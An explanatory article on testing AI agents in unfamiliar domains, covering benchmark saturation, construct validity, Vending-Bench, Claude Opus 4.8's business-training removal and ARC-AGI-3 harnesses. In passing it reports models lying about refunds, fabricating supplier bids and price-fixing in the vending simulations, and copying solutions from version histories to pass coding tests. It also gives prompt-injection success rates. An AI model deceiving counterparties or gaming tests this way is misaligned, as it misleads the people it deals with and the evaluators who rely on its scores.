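# Evaluating AI agents by moving them into unfamiliar real-world domains

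## Why change the domain and not only the difficulty

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can use tools and take many steps towards a goal. Many of the best-known tests of agents consist of programming work. Evaluators have also begun to give capable agents different jobs, such as stocking a vending machine or managing a café, to see how much of their competence carries over. The competence that carries over is called transfer. The company Andon Labs began with a simulated vending machine and went on to real vending machines, a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations, as its co-founder Petersson (2026) recounts in the conference talk *Vending-Bench*.

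Testing an agent in a café needs a justification because it is much more trouble than writing harder programming problems. Developers write harder problems constantly, and code is easy to score because it either passes its tests or fails them.

### One bug

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a small flaw that let usernames end with a line break. Its rule for valid usernames was a text pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix was to replace `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

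That bug is now one of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method). As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the agent receives the text of the bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must change the code to fix the bug. Two sets of tests, which the agent never sees, then check the change. One set fails on the old code and passes only if the bug is gone. The other set passes on the old code and must still pass after the change, which catches damage elsewhere. The agent solves the problem only if every test passes.

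A language model alone only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies the loop, the tools, the memory and the instructions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which introduced the simulated vending machine, describes the simplest version, in which the model calls a tool, gets the result back, and calls another. A run is one complete attempt, from the bug report to the finished change. Results vary from run to run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

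The same guide gives an example of how much a score can depend on things other than the model. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed.

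### Difficulty, horizon and domain

Suppose an agent fixes the Django bug reliably. There are three ways to ask more of it.

An evaluator can raise the difficulty, meaning how demanding a task is within one kind of work. SWE-bench Verified also contains a bug from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, in which a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic leaves out zero when zero is a root. The agent has to follow some number theory to fix it. Otherwise the work is the same, since the agent still receives a bug report and submits a patch that hidden tests check.

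An evaluator can also lengthen the horizon, which is how long the task runs, measured in steps, simulated days or the time a skilled person would need. Nicholas Carlini used Claude agents to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, which took weeks of agent time according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). Many steps in such a project are probably no harder than the SymPy bug, but the agents have to keep all of them consistent with each other.

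Or the evaluator can change the domain: the kind of work, with its own tasks, tools, counterparties and measures of success. The bug-fixing agent now has to keep a vending machine in profit. It must find suppliers, haggle with them and guess what customers will pay, and no test suite exists for any of that, only the money in the account. There are half-steps too. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, and what interested them was the certificates, the privacy policy and the compliance forms, since they already knew that agents could write the code. (They call this an open-world evaluation, a long real task that an agent attempts once or a few times and that people judge mainly by reading its logs.)

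A task's length and the kind of work it involves can vary separately. In his talk, Petersson showed a chart of how many turns different benchmarks take. τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines rather than programming, takes only about 10 turns. A typical task in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, takes about 75, and the second version of Vending-Bench takes 2,000. These figures are rough, because Claude made the chart and Petersson said he had not checked every benchmark, but the gap is wide enough to make failures hard to interpret. Vending-Bench differs from a bug fix in both length and kind of work, so an agent that fixes bugs well but goes bankrupt in Vending-Bench may have failed because of either difference. If the same agent also works reliably through weeks of coding, length alone becomes a poor explanation.

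### How coding tests wear out

As models improve, they solve the easy items in a benchmark first, and a growing share of the questions can no longer be used to distinguish better models from worse ones. This is usually called saturation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the result as a treadmill and illustrates it with GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests from 2018, and SuperGLUE, its 2019 successor.

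Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define it without any reference to human performance. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and also close to the ceiling that the scores suggest. To measure the closeness, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ (as fractions) on a benchmark of n questions, and estimate the noise in the difference between them:

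SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

They divide the gap s₁ − s₅ by this noise to get R, and their saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is near 0 when the top scores are far apart and near 1 when they are indistinguishable. For example, with 500 questions, a best score of 80% and a fifth-best of 78%, the noise is about 0.12, R is about 0.16, and the index is 0.97. Of the 60 text benchmarks in their sample, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

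The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends a good deal on a convention. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, where ordinary sampling theory would divide by n, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating. This treats a 500-question test as if it had about 22 questions. With the full 500, the index in the example drops from 0.97 to 0.55, which they would class as moderate. When they switch to n in their own sensitivity check, the ranking of the benchmarks holds up well (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same class. And if a test was a good one, saturation may simply mean that models have learned the task.

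In coding, the trouble is visible without any index. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. OpenAI had engineers remove its faulty problems and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By February 2026 the top score had taken six months to rise from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, so part of the apparent difficulty came from defects in the benchmark. One of the faulty problems was the SymPy bug. Its report describes a single bug but its hidden tests cover three, so models often fixed the reported bug correctly and still failed.

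When given only the problem's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the Django bug report and the official fix, including line numbers. If a model saw the answer in training, its success on the problem is weak evidence that it can fix bugs.

In February, OpenAI advised moving to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic programming tasks. Frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a new audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and retracts the February advice. (The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026.) If the estimate is right, at most about 70% of the tasks are sound, so a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken ones. Some of the tests were too lax and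 accepted incomplete work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

When a test stops being useful, its replacement can stay in the same domain. OpenAI, for example, calls for new coding problems written for the purpose by experienced developers. Keeping such problems secret might also help. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private test sets resist saturation, but their sample included only four, too few to rule the idea out. A benchmark in a new domain, such as running a vending machine, can also saturate. The better argument for changing the domain concerns the claims people use the score to support.

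### What a coding score is evidence for

People test whether an agent can repair Django's username rule mainly to learn whether it can write software or, more ambitiously, complete a long piece of work without supervision. Social scientists call such an ability a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as something we can't measure directly the way we measure height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

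Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity, that a test should measure what it is supposed to, for tests of things like personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks from the major conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered any evidence of construct validity. The articles run only to 2024, so the review mostly predates current agent tests, but one of its examples applies to them too. The AIME mathematics exam has hard questions, but they cover only a narrow part of the subject. Students sit it without calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score is therefore weak evidence of how it handles large numbers.

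Construct validity has two standard checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Suppose an agent does well on five coding benchmarks. That is decent support for the claim that it is good at coding, but hardly any for the claim that it is good at long, independent work in general, because an agent with excellent coding skill and no other talent would produce the same five scores. A sixth coding benchmark would not help, however hard it was. To tell whether the agent has the general ability or only coding skill, an evaluator needs a task that requires planning and persistence but very little code.

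Training makes this more pressing. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task specified precisely enough to score is also specified precisely enough to optimize for. In reinforcement learning, a developer repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever earns a higher score, and when the task is to fix a bug, a test suite can compute that score automatically. Harbor, a platform for running agent benchmarks, also supports this kind of training. Keeping the benchmark problems out of the training data only partly solves the problem, since the training problems may closely resemble them.

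How much of this training goes into coding is harder to establish. Petersson assumes that current models have trained very hard on long coding tasks, but the available numbers are indirect. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. It finds that agent development is skewed towards programming, while most employment and economic value lie elsewhere. These figures count test tasks, but if training runs increasingly look like benchmarks, as Kapoor and colleagues say, training is probably skewed towards programming too.

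Work is off-distribution for a model when it is unlike anything in the model's training. Running a small business may be off-distribution for an agent trained on coding, but it may not stay that way. A simulated shop scored by its bank balance is about as easy to train on as a bug with a test suite, and once a developer has trained a model on the shop, it is no longer an unfamiliar domain for that model.

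### How Vending-Bench acquired a second purpose

Backlund and Petersson built Vending-Bench to test models on very long tasks, not to study transfer. Petersson says that in 2024 most benchmarks asked single questions, and almost none tested the very long tasks that the two founders expected models to carry out one day. They thought of having a model run a business, doubted that it could, and picked the simplest business that came to mind.

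Their February 2025 paper gives the scientific reason. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that language models lacked long-term coherence, the ability to keep a task on course over a long period. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that models benefit far less than people from extra time, but only on very complex tasks. Backlund and Petersson wanted a task that was long but not complex. Ordering stock, filling the machine and setting a price are each easy, so if an agent failed after months of simulated trading, the likely cause would be the length of the task.

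By 2026 long tests were common, mostly in coding. Petersson said he thought the benchmark's purpose had lately become to find out whether models trained heavily on long coding tasks generalize to other, "off-distribution" domains such as running a business.

These purposes require different simulation designs. A test of coherence works best when buying and pricing are so easy that an agent can fail only by losing track of what it is doing, while a test of transfer works best when they take real skill of a kind that coding does not teach. The closing bank balance reflects both abilities, so an agent may finish with little money because it forgot what it ordered, or because it negotiated badly despite keeping perfect records. An evaluator can tell which only by reading the logs.

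Success in a new domain shows at least that this model, in this harness, could do this job once. To conclude that the agent has a general ability, an evaluator has to rule out that the developer trained the model on something similar, and needs a baseline from a person or a simple program on the same task, in case the job was easy. Failure is harder to interpret because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, an agent fully capable of a task can still fail it because of a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a badly built button. An agent that fixes bugs in a prepared copy of the code seldom runs into these obstacles, while one that has to open accounts and pay suppliers may meet all of them before it sells anything.

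## Choosing a domain and checking that it is new to the model

Most human work would make a poor test for an agent. A therapist's results take months to appear and are hard to count, and plumbing has to be done by hand. The vending machine turned out to be a good choice, and the reasons it works are a fair guide to picking another domain.

### What makes a domain usable

The steps in running a vending machine are simple by design, so an evaluator can check each one separately before blaming a failure on how the agent combines them.

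The outcome also comes in a single unit. In Vending-Bench 2, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.8 describes it, the agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated machine for a year, and its score is the final bank balance. Many professional tasks have no such natural total. The same card gives results on the Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model grades legal documents against a long list of criteria, with a median of 56 per task. Opus 4.8 met 89.01% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 9.62% of the tasks. Either number is a defensible score, and they give opposite impressions of whether the model can do legal work. In a business, a late delivery and an overpriced order both cost dollars, so nobody has to decide how to weigh them. (The balance does leave out how the agent earned the money.)

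A good domain also includes other parties who react to what the agent does. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs added suppliers who try to cheat the agent, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. Unlike a static folder of legal documents, a supplier can respond to the agent, for example by answering a weak offer with a worse one.

Finally, the work should also exist outside the simulation. Anthropic had Claude run a real business in Project Vend, so people can compare how an agent behaves in the simulation with how it behaves with real customers. A real counterpart can also provide a human baseline. Vending-Bench 2 doesn't have a measured one, but Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year.

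### New to the model, or new to its developers as well

A domain with all these features can still be a poor test of transfer if the model has already practised it. Prior practice is hard to define, because a developer can prepare a system for a task that the system has never encountered.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of generalization. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations new to the system. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. Suppose an engineer studies a few hundred photographs and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs, and the program then classifies a new photograph correctly. The photograph was new to the program, but much of the intelligence on display is the engineer's, because the engineer knew the task would be to tell cats from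 dogs.

Chollet's historical example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its author, Evans, knew the form of the puzzles, so he could work out how to solve them and code the method. A high score on such a test is evidence of broader ability in a person, who presumably has not had the answers built in, but not in the program.

The developer-aware test is stronger because it keeps developers from preparing the system for the task. Chollet argues that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, experimenters can "buy" any level of skill at a task they know about, and the score then reflects that knowledge or data. If the developers didn't know what the task would be, whatever the system does well must come from something more general than preparation for it.

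Chollet also grades generalization by how much new situations differ from those a system has already handled. Local generalization means handling new examples of a known task, and broad generalization means handling a wide category of tasks, including situations the developers couldn't have foreseen. He puts CoinRun, a video game whose levels are generated by a program, in the local category because new levels come from the same generator as the training levels. By the same reasoning, rerunning a simulated shop with a different random seed changes little. Customers buy different drinks on different days, but an agent trained on the shop could still use what it learned about how the shop works.

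If the distinction is applied strictly to language models, almost no real work counts as new. Their training text covers much of what people have written, including plenty about retail, and their developers know that shops exist. It is more useful to ask whether anyone prepared the model for this kind of task, by training it on similar tasks or writing a harness for them. Any developer could have built something like Vending-Bench to train on since it came out.

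### Claude Opus 4.8 and the missing training

Outsiders rarely learn whether a developer has done so. An exception is Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May 2026 as the successor to Opus 4.7. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that Opus 4.7 had received training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". It found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8.

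The new model did much worse at running the vending machine. Anthropic reports final balances at two effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Model | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs published its own account, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the same day. It also reports that the model lost to Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending machines, and that it regressed on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial reasoning.

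Anthropic writes that Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and worse at negotiating because its training no longer covered business or hostile counterparties. The logs fit this explanation well. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

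If the lost training had made the model easier to fool in general, the model might also do worse on tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The results are mixed. When agents operated a computer's graphical interface without extra safeguards, single attacks succeeded 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.46% against Opus 4.7 (both with reasoning switched on). In a web browser, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 40.0% against Opus 4.7, but the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which probably biased the comparison in favor of Opus 4.8.

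Another possible reason Opus 4.8 earned less is that it behaved better. Earlier Claude models had lied about refunds and used other deceptive tactics in the simulation. Andon Labs found none of that in Opus 4.8, only price-fixing, which it did less often. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the later Claude Opus 5 set a record mean balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. An invented rival offer can help in a negotiation, so Opus 4.8's honesty may explain some of its worse prices.

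Scruples don't explain the money lost to scammers, though, since being honest doesn't require paying for a worthless membership. They also don't explain why Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, or why in the Arena it kept its Coke price well above its competitors' after sales had stopped. Even when the model turned down a collusive deal, scruples may not have been the reason. Andon Labs thought it was usually fear of a penalty in the simulation.

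The table suggests another cause, unrelated to business, because more effort helped Opus 4.7 but hurt Opus 4.8. Andon Labs has a hypothesis that involves the agent's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long run fills the context, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which loses details. This is called compaction. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as at High and went through more than twice as many compactions. It also rewrote its strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE".

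Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 at High effort reasoned about as much as Opus 4.7 at Max, so comparing those two runs gives a rough idea of how much the excess reasoning matters. Opus 4.8's balance was $5,787 and Opus 4.7's was $10,937, a gap of $5,150. With both models at Max, the gap is $7,945. This suggests that the excess reasoning accounts for about a third of the shortfall. The estimate is loose, because balances vary a lot between runs and the effort setting may change more than the number of compactions. But it is consistent with the lost training having substantially lowered Opus 4.8's balance.

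A general decline in ability is the least plausible explanation. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests, including some that resemble office work. On AutomationBench, where an agent uses a simulated company's software to carry out workflows in sales, finance and other departments, Opus 4.8 scored 15.5% and Opus 4.7 scored 9.9%. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Opus 4.8 also had the highest score of any model tested up to then on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks. AutomationBench covers many business tasks but has no supplier who lies about prices, so the contrast with Vending-Bench again suggests that the explanation lies in how the model deals with adversaries.

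### The floor plans

Blueprint-Bench 2 fits this account badly because nobody in the test sells anything or tries to cheat the agent. For each of 50 apartments in turn, the agent looks at about 20 interior photographs and draws a floor plan showing the rooms, their sizes and the connections between them. A program then compares the plan with the real layout, mostly by checking which rooms connect, and gives a score where 0 is a random guess and 1 is a perfect plan. People score about 0.59 on a subset of the apartments, according to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*.

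The drop may have occurred because the removed training taught something broader than business, such as checking one's beliefs against evidence, although neither company suggests this. Trouble with memory is a more plausible explanation. The agent carries a notepad from one apartment to the next, so a model that clutters its notes in the vending business could clutter them here too. Rerunning Blueprint-Bench 2 at High effort would be a cheap way to test this. Another possibility is that Anthropic changed something else between the two models that affects spatial reasoning. The lost training could still explain the vending results, but the drop shows that something else about the model changed as well.

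To settle the question, Anthropic would have to train Opus 4.8 twice, once with the business component and once without, and run both versions on all three tests. Its discussion of the Vending-Bench result doesn't include this comparison. Comparing two successive releases wouldn't settle the question, because they differ in too many other ways.

The case still changes how one should read earlier scores. Opus 4.7's $10,937 partly reflected business training, so it is weaker evidence that coding skill carries over to business. Opus 4.8 was a fairer test of transfer because it is a better programmer and had less of that training. It ended the year with about half as much money or less, but it turned $500 into several thousand dollars without the special preparation, so a good deal of competence may have carried over. Outsiders don't know, however, what other relevant training it received. Anthropic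 says it is working on new training to improve business skills without the dishonesty, so later Claude models may again have been trained for business.

### Invented worlds

One way to avoid this guessing is to invent a domain that nobody could have trained for. The most ambitious attempt is the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of video games without instructions, introduced in March. The benchmark follows from the 2019 argument by Chollet, who co-founded the foundation.

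Each game shows the player a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and sees what changes. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so has to work them out by experimenting and then win a series of levels that get harder. The designers kept out language, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so that the games depend only on abilities such as recognizing objects and understanding that they fall or bounce.

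To check whether two games really differ, they also wrote a program to solve each game, then asked whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than the two combined. If it could, the games shared too much logic. A similar test could work for real jobs, at least informally. For example, if an agent's instructions for running a vending machine would also cover a snack kiosk with little added, the kiosk is hardly a new domain.

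The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, split evenly between tests of commercial models and an official competition. It made the private games different in kind from the public ones because it had learned from its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, that secrecy is not enough. Their tasks were grid puzzles, and the official test puzzles, though private, resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. During one evaluation, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours by the number codes that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This strongly suggests that its training included a lot of ARC material.

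A score in ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human takes *h* actions to finish a level and the agent takes *a*, the level score is

(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above human efficiency. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. This is the basis of its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games, which doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

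At release, the best model on the private games, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

### What the two harnesses measure

ARC Prize's own harness, called Standard, is deliberately minimal and the same for every developer's models. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and compacts long conversations.

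OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown why this matters. OpenAI looked at the logs because it was puzzled that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly at simple games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to about a sixth.

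Those were the easier public games, and OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found a similar pattern when it tested Astra on private games. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", while its best score with the Standard harness was 62.7%, at the maximum setting. The memory settings made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

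Neither setting contains any advice about the games, unlike the kind of harness that the foundation warns against. In early tests, researchers built harnesses after studying a few public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The 97.1% came from the researchers' own insight into certain games. Keeping a model's reasoning is more like letting a human player remember the last move.

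The Provider Adapter result therefore seems the better guide to what Astra can do in an unfamiliar setting, while the Standard result is better for comparing models. The most widely repeated comparison is misleading because it mixes the two. It sets Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

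It is less clear than it was in March whether the games were still new to Astra's developers. The private games remained secret, but OpenAI's staff had by then studied the public ones closely enough to publish an article about them. A developer could also create and train on look-alike games, which the foundation calls domain-specific overfitting. Nothing public shows that OpenAI did this, and the designers made the private games unlike the public ones, which gives some protection. Even so, a score of 62.7% under the stricter conditions is hard to reconcile with the foundation's April statement that the latest reasoning models show limited ability to cover novel domains.

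An invented domain gives an evaluator more control over novelty than a real one can, and it allows a fair comparison with people who are also seeing the task for the first time. However, it isn't closely connected to real work. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. The games also don't involve negotiating with suppliers or serving customers, so an agent that learns them quickly might still make bad business decisions, such as paying $9,000 for a membership.

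A task can also be unfamiliar when its materials are familiar. In *Blueprint-Bench*, the first version of the floor-plan test, Petersson, Backlund and colleagues (2025) argue that photographs are well within what models have trained on, but reconstructing a layout from them takes real spatial reasoning. Evaluators can look for ordinary jobs that likewise use inputs any model can read, but in a way that few developers have thought to train models for.

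### Covering more of the working world

Finding such jobs is easier with a map of what existing tests cover. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* provides one by comparing benchmarks with US occupations, and this comparison found the heavy tilt towards programming. Benchmark designers have lacked a common way to classify work, so it was hard to tell whether two tests covered the same kind. The study sorts tasks by area of work, such as administrative support, and by underlying skill, such as gathering information. It also finds that tasks within one area differ widely in complexity, so a benchmark that includes administrative work may cover only the easy tasks.

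The areas that few benchmarks cover are natural candidates when choosing a domain. But the map includes only benchmarks, so it would not show private training, such as Opus 4.7's training in business.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests many occupations at once. Its designers worked with more than 250 industry experts to develop over 1,000 tasks with verifiable outcomes. They used the US government's classification of occupations to define 55 fields of non-physical work in 13 industry groups. In the hardest tier, agents fully complete fewer than 1% of tasks on average across common combinations of model and harness. The best combination may do better, and full completion may be a severe standard, as the gap between 9.62% and 89.01% on the legal benchmark suggests.

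Covering many fields makes it less likely that a good score reflects one well-practised skill, but it makes the result for each field less precise. For example, 1,000 tasks spread evenly give about 18 per field, and a measured success rate of 50% on that many tasks has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Such a test can be much more informative about an agent's overall range than about whether it would make a good bookkeeper.

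Breadth doesn't guarantee novelty either. Chollet argued in response to the multi-task benchmarks of 2019 that if developers know the tasks in advance, a benchmark still measures skills they can prepare for, no matter how many tasks it includes. *Agents' Last Exam* is less open to this objection than they were, because its designers keep adding tasks and because preparing for 55 fields takes far more work than preparing for one. But large developers have the money to train on tasks in many fields.

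### Judging unfamiliarity from outside

An evaluator outside the laboratory can't inspect the training data and has to rely on indirect evidence. Several checks are practical:

- Compare the date when the task became public with the model's release date. If the task came first, the developers had a chance to prepare, and a private version of the same task only partly removes that chance.
- Read the system card for any mention of training on similar work, and go back to the question when the next model's card appears. Anthropic's account of Opus 4.7's business training is in the card for Opus 4.8.
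- Estimate how much work it would take to turn the task into training. A simulator with an automatic score needs very little, while a café that has to wait weeks for real customers needs a great deal.
- Search the logs for knowledge that the prompt didn't supply, as with Gemini 3 and the colour codes. In a simulated shop, this might be the name of a supplier the agent hasn't yet discovered.
- Change the rules of the domain and run it again, for example by making customers loyal to brands instead of hunting for the lowest price. A model that has learned the published version should lose more than people do when they face the same change.
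- Look at the model's results next to its predecessor's in several domains. A large gain in one domain, with little movement elsewhere, suggests that the developer trained for it.
- Repeat the test with a different effort setting and a harness that preserves the agent's memory before blaming a poor result on unfamiliarity. GPT-5.6 Sol looked lost in the ARC games partly because the harness kept erasing what it had worked out.

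## Building a simulated business

An evaluator who tests an agent on a simulated vending machine must also supply a clock, suppliers that answer e-mail, customers, and a rule for when the business has failed. The first Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in February 2025, has few enough parts for a reader to follow them all. Current leaderboards use a messier second version with the same core.

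### The machine and its operator

The agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, and pays $2 a day to operate it. The machine has twelve slots in four rows, two rows for small items and two for large ones. The agent has to find goods, buy them, get them into the machine, price them and collect the money.

The main agent does the office work itself, using tools to send e-mail, search the web, and check its storage and bank balance. A second agent, called the sub-agent, handles the physical work of filling the machine, setting prices, counting the contents and collecting the cash. The main agent gives it instructions in ordinary language and can ask afterwards what it did. Backlund and Petersson wanted this to resemble an AI manager directing people or robots. The setup also allows realistic mistakes, such as wrong instructions and misleading reports.

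Simulated time passes only when the agent acts. Each tool call takes 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. Every morning it learns what customers bought and whether it has new mail.

At each step the model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of the history (a token is a word or a piece of one), while a typical run uses about 25 million. To make up for this, the agent can keep notes of any length in three places. One is a scratchpad for free text. Another stores entries under labels, such as a wholesaler's address under the wholesaler's name. The third is a database that searches by meaning. It turns each note and each query into a list of numbers, then returns the notes whose numbers are most similar to the query's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in the scratchpad every day but never read any of them, although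 writing them may have helped it to reason.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash, plus any cash still in the machine, plus its unsold stock at the wholesale price.

The fee changes how agents behave. In a side experiment with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, raising the fee to $5 ended every run before day 100. Removing the fee didn't increase sales, and the agent tended to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day.

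### Suppliers that a language model writes

Suppose the agent wants to sell cola. It searches for popular vending products, then for wholesalers near its address, and e-mails one to ask what it sells. The message never reaches the real company. If the e-mail address belongs to an actual wholesaler, the simulation looks up the company's products with the search engine Perplexity, and OpenAI's GPT-4o uses the results to write a plausible reply, which arrives the next day.

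To place an order, the agent must write back with the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number that the supplier can charge. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent receives another e-mail once they are in storage.

Having GPT-4o write the suppliers' replies from search results saves the designers from inventing a wholesale market, and the agent has to write business e-mails instead of filling in an order form. It also gives the designers less control. A supplier's offer depends on what the search returns and how GPT-4o words the answer, so two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the agent.

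### A formula for customers

The original version has no individual customers. Once a day, a formula calculates how many units of each product the machine sells. It starts from three numbers, which GPT-4o makes up for each product and the simulation then stores:

- base sales, the number of units the machine sells on an ordinary day at an ordinary price
- the reference price, which is that ordinary price
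- the price elasticity, which says how strongly sales react to price (at −1.5, a price 1% above the reference costs 1.5% of sales)

Backlund and Petersson describe the calculation in words. The most direct reading of it is

units = base sales × [1 + elasticity × (price − reference) / reference] × day, month and weather × variety

The variety multiplier rewards a good range of products and penalizes an excessive one by up to 50%. Finally, the simulation adds random noise, rounds to a whole number and caps the result at the machine's stock.

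Here is an example with invented numbers. A drink has base sales of 6, a reference price of $2.00 and an elasticity of −1.5. It is a weekend, which multiplies sales by 1.2, and the variety multiplier is 1. The agent charges $2.50, which is 25% above the reference price. The price effect is

1 + (−1.5 × 0.25) = 0.625

and expected sales are 6 × 0.625 × 1.2 = 4.5 units before noise. At $2.00 they would be 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 units.

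If the drink costs $1.00 wholesale, the agent makes $1.50 on each unit at the higher price, or 4.5 × $1.50 = $6.75 for the day. At the reference price it makes $1.00 on each unit, or 7.2 × $1.00 = $7.20. The 50-cent increase therefore reduces the day's profit by $0.45.

A smaller increase would have raised profit, but only slightly. Daily profit in the example peaks at $7.35, when the price is about $2.17. That is only 15 cents more than the agent makes at the reference price of $2.00. If the agent instead keeps the price at $2.00 and bargains the wholesale cost down from $1.00 to $0.50, its daily profit rises from $7.20 to $10.80. In a simulation built like this, an agent can gain much more from buying well than from fine-tuning its prices.

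### The results of 2025

Andon Labs gave each model five runs. The models are long out of date, but the results explain much of what Andon Labs changed afterwards. These are five of the ten rows in the original table:

| Operator | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| One human | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
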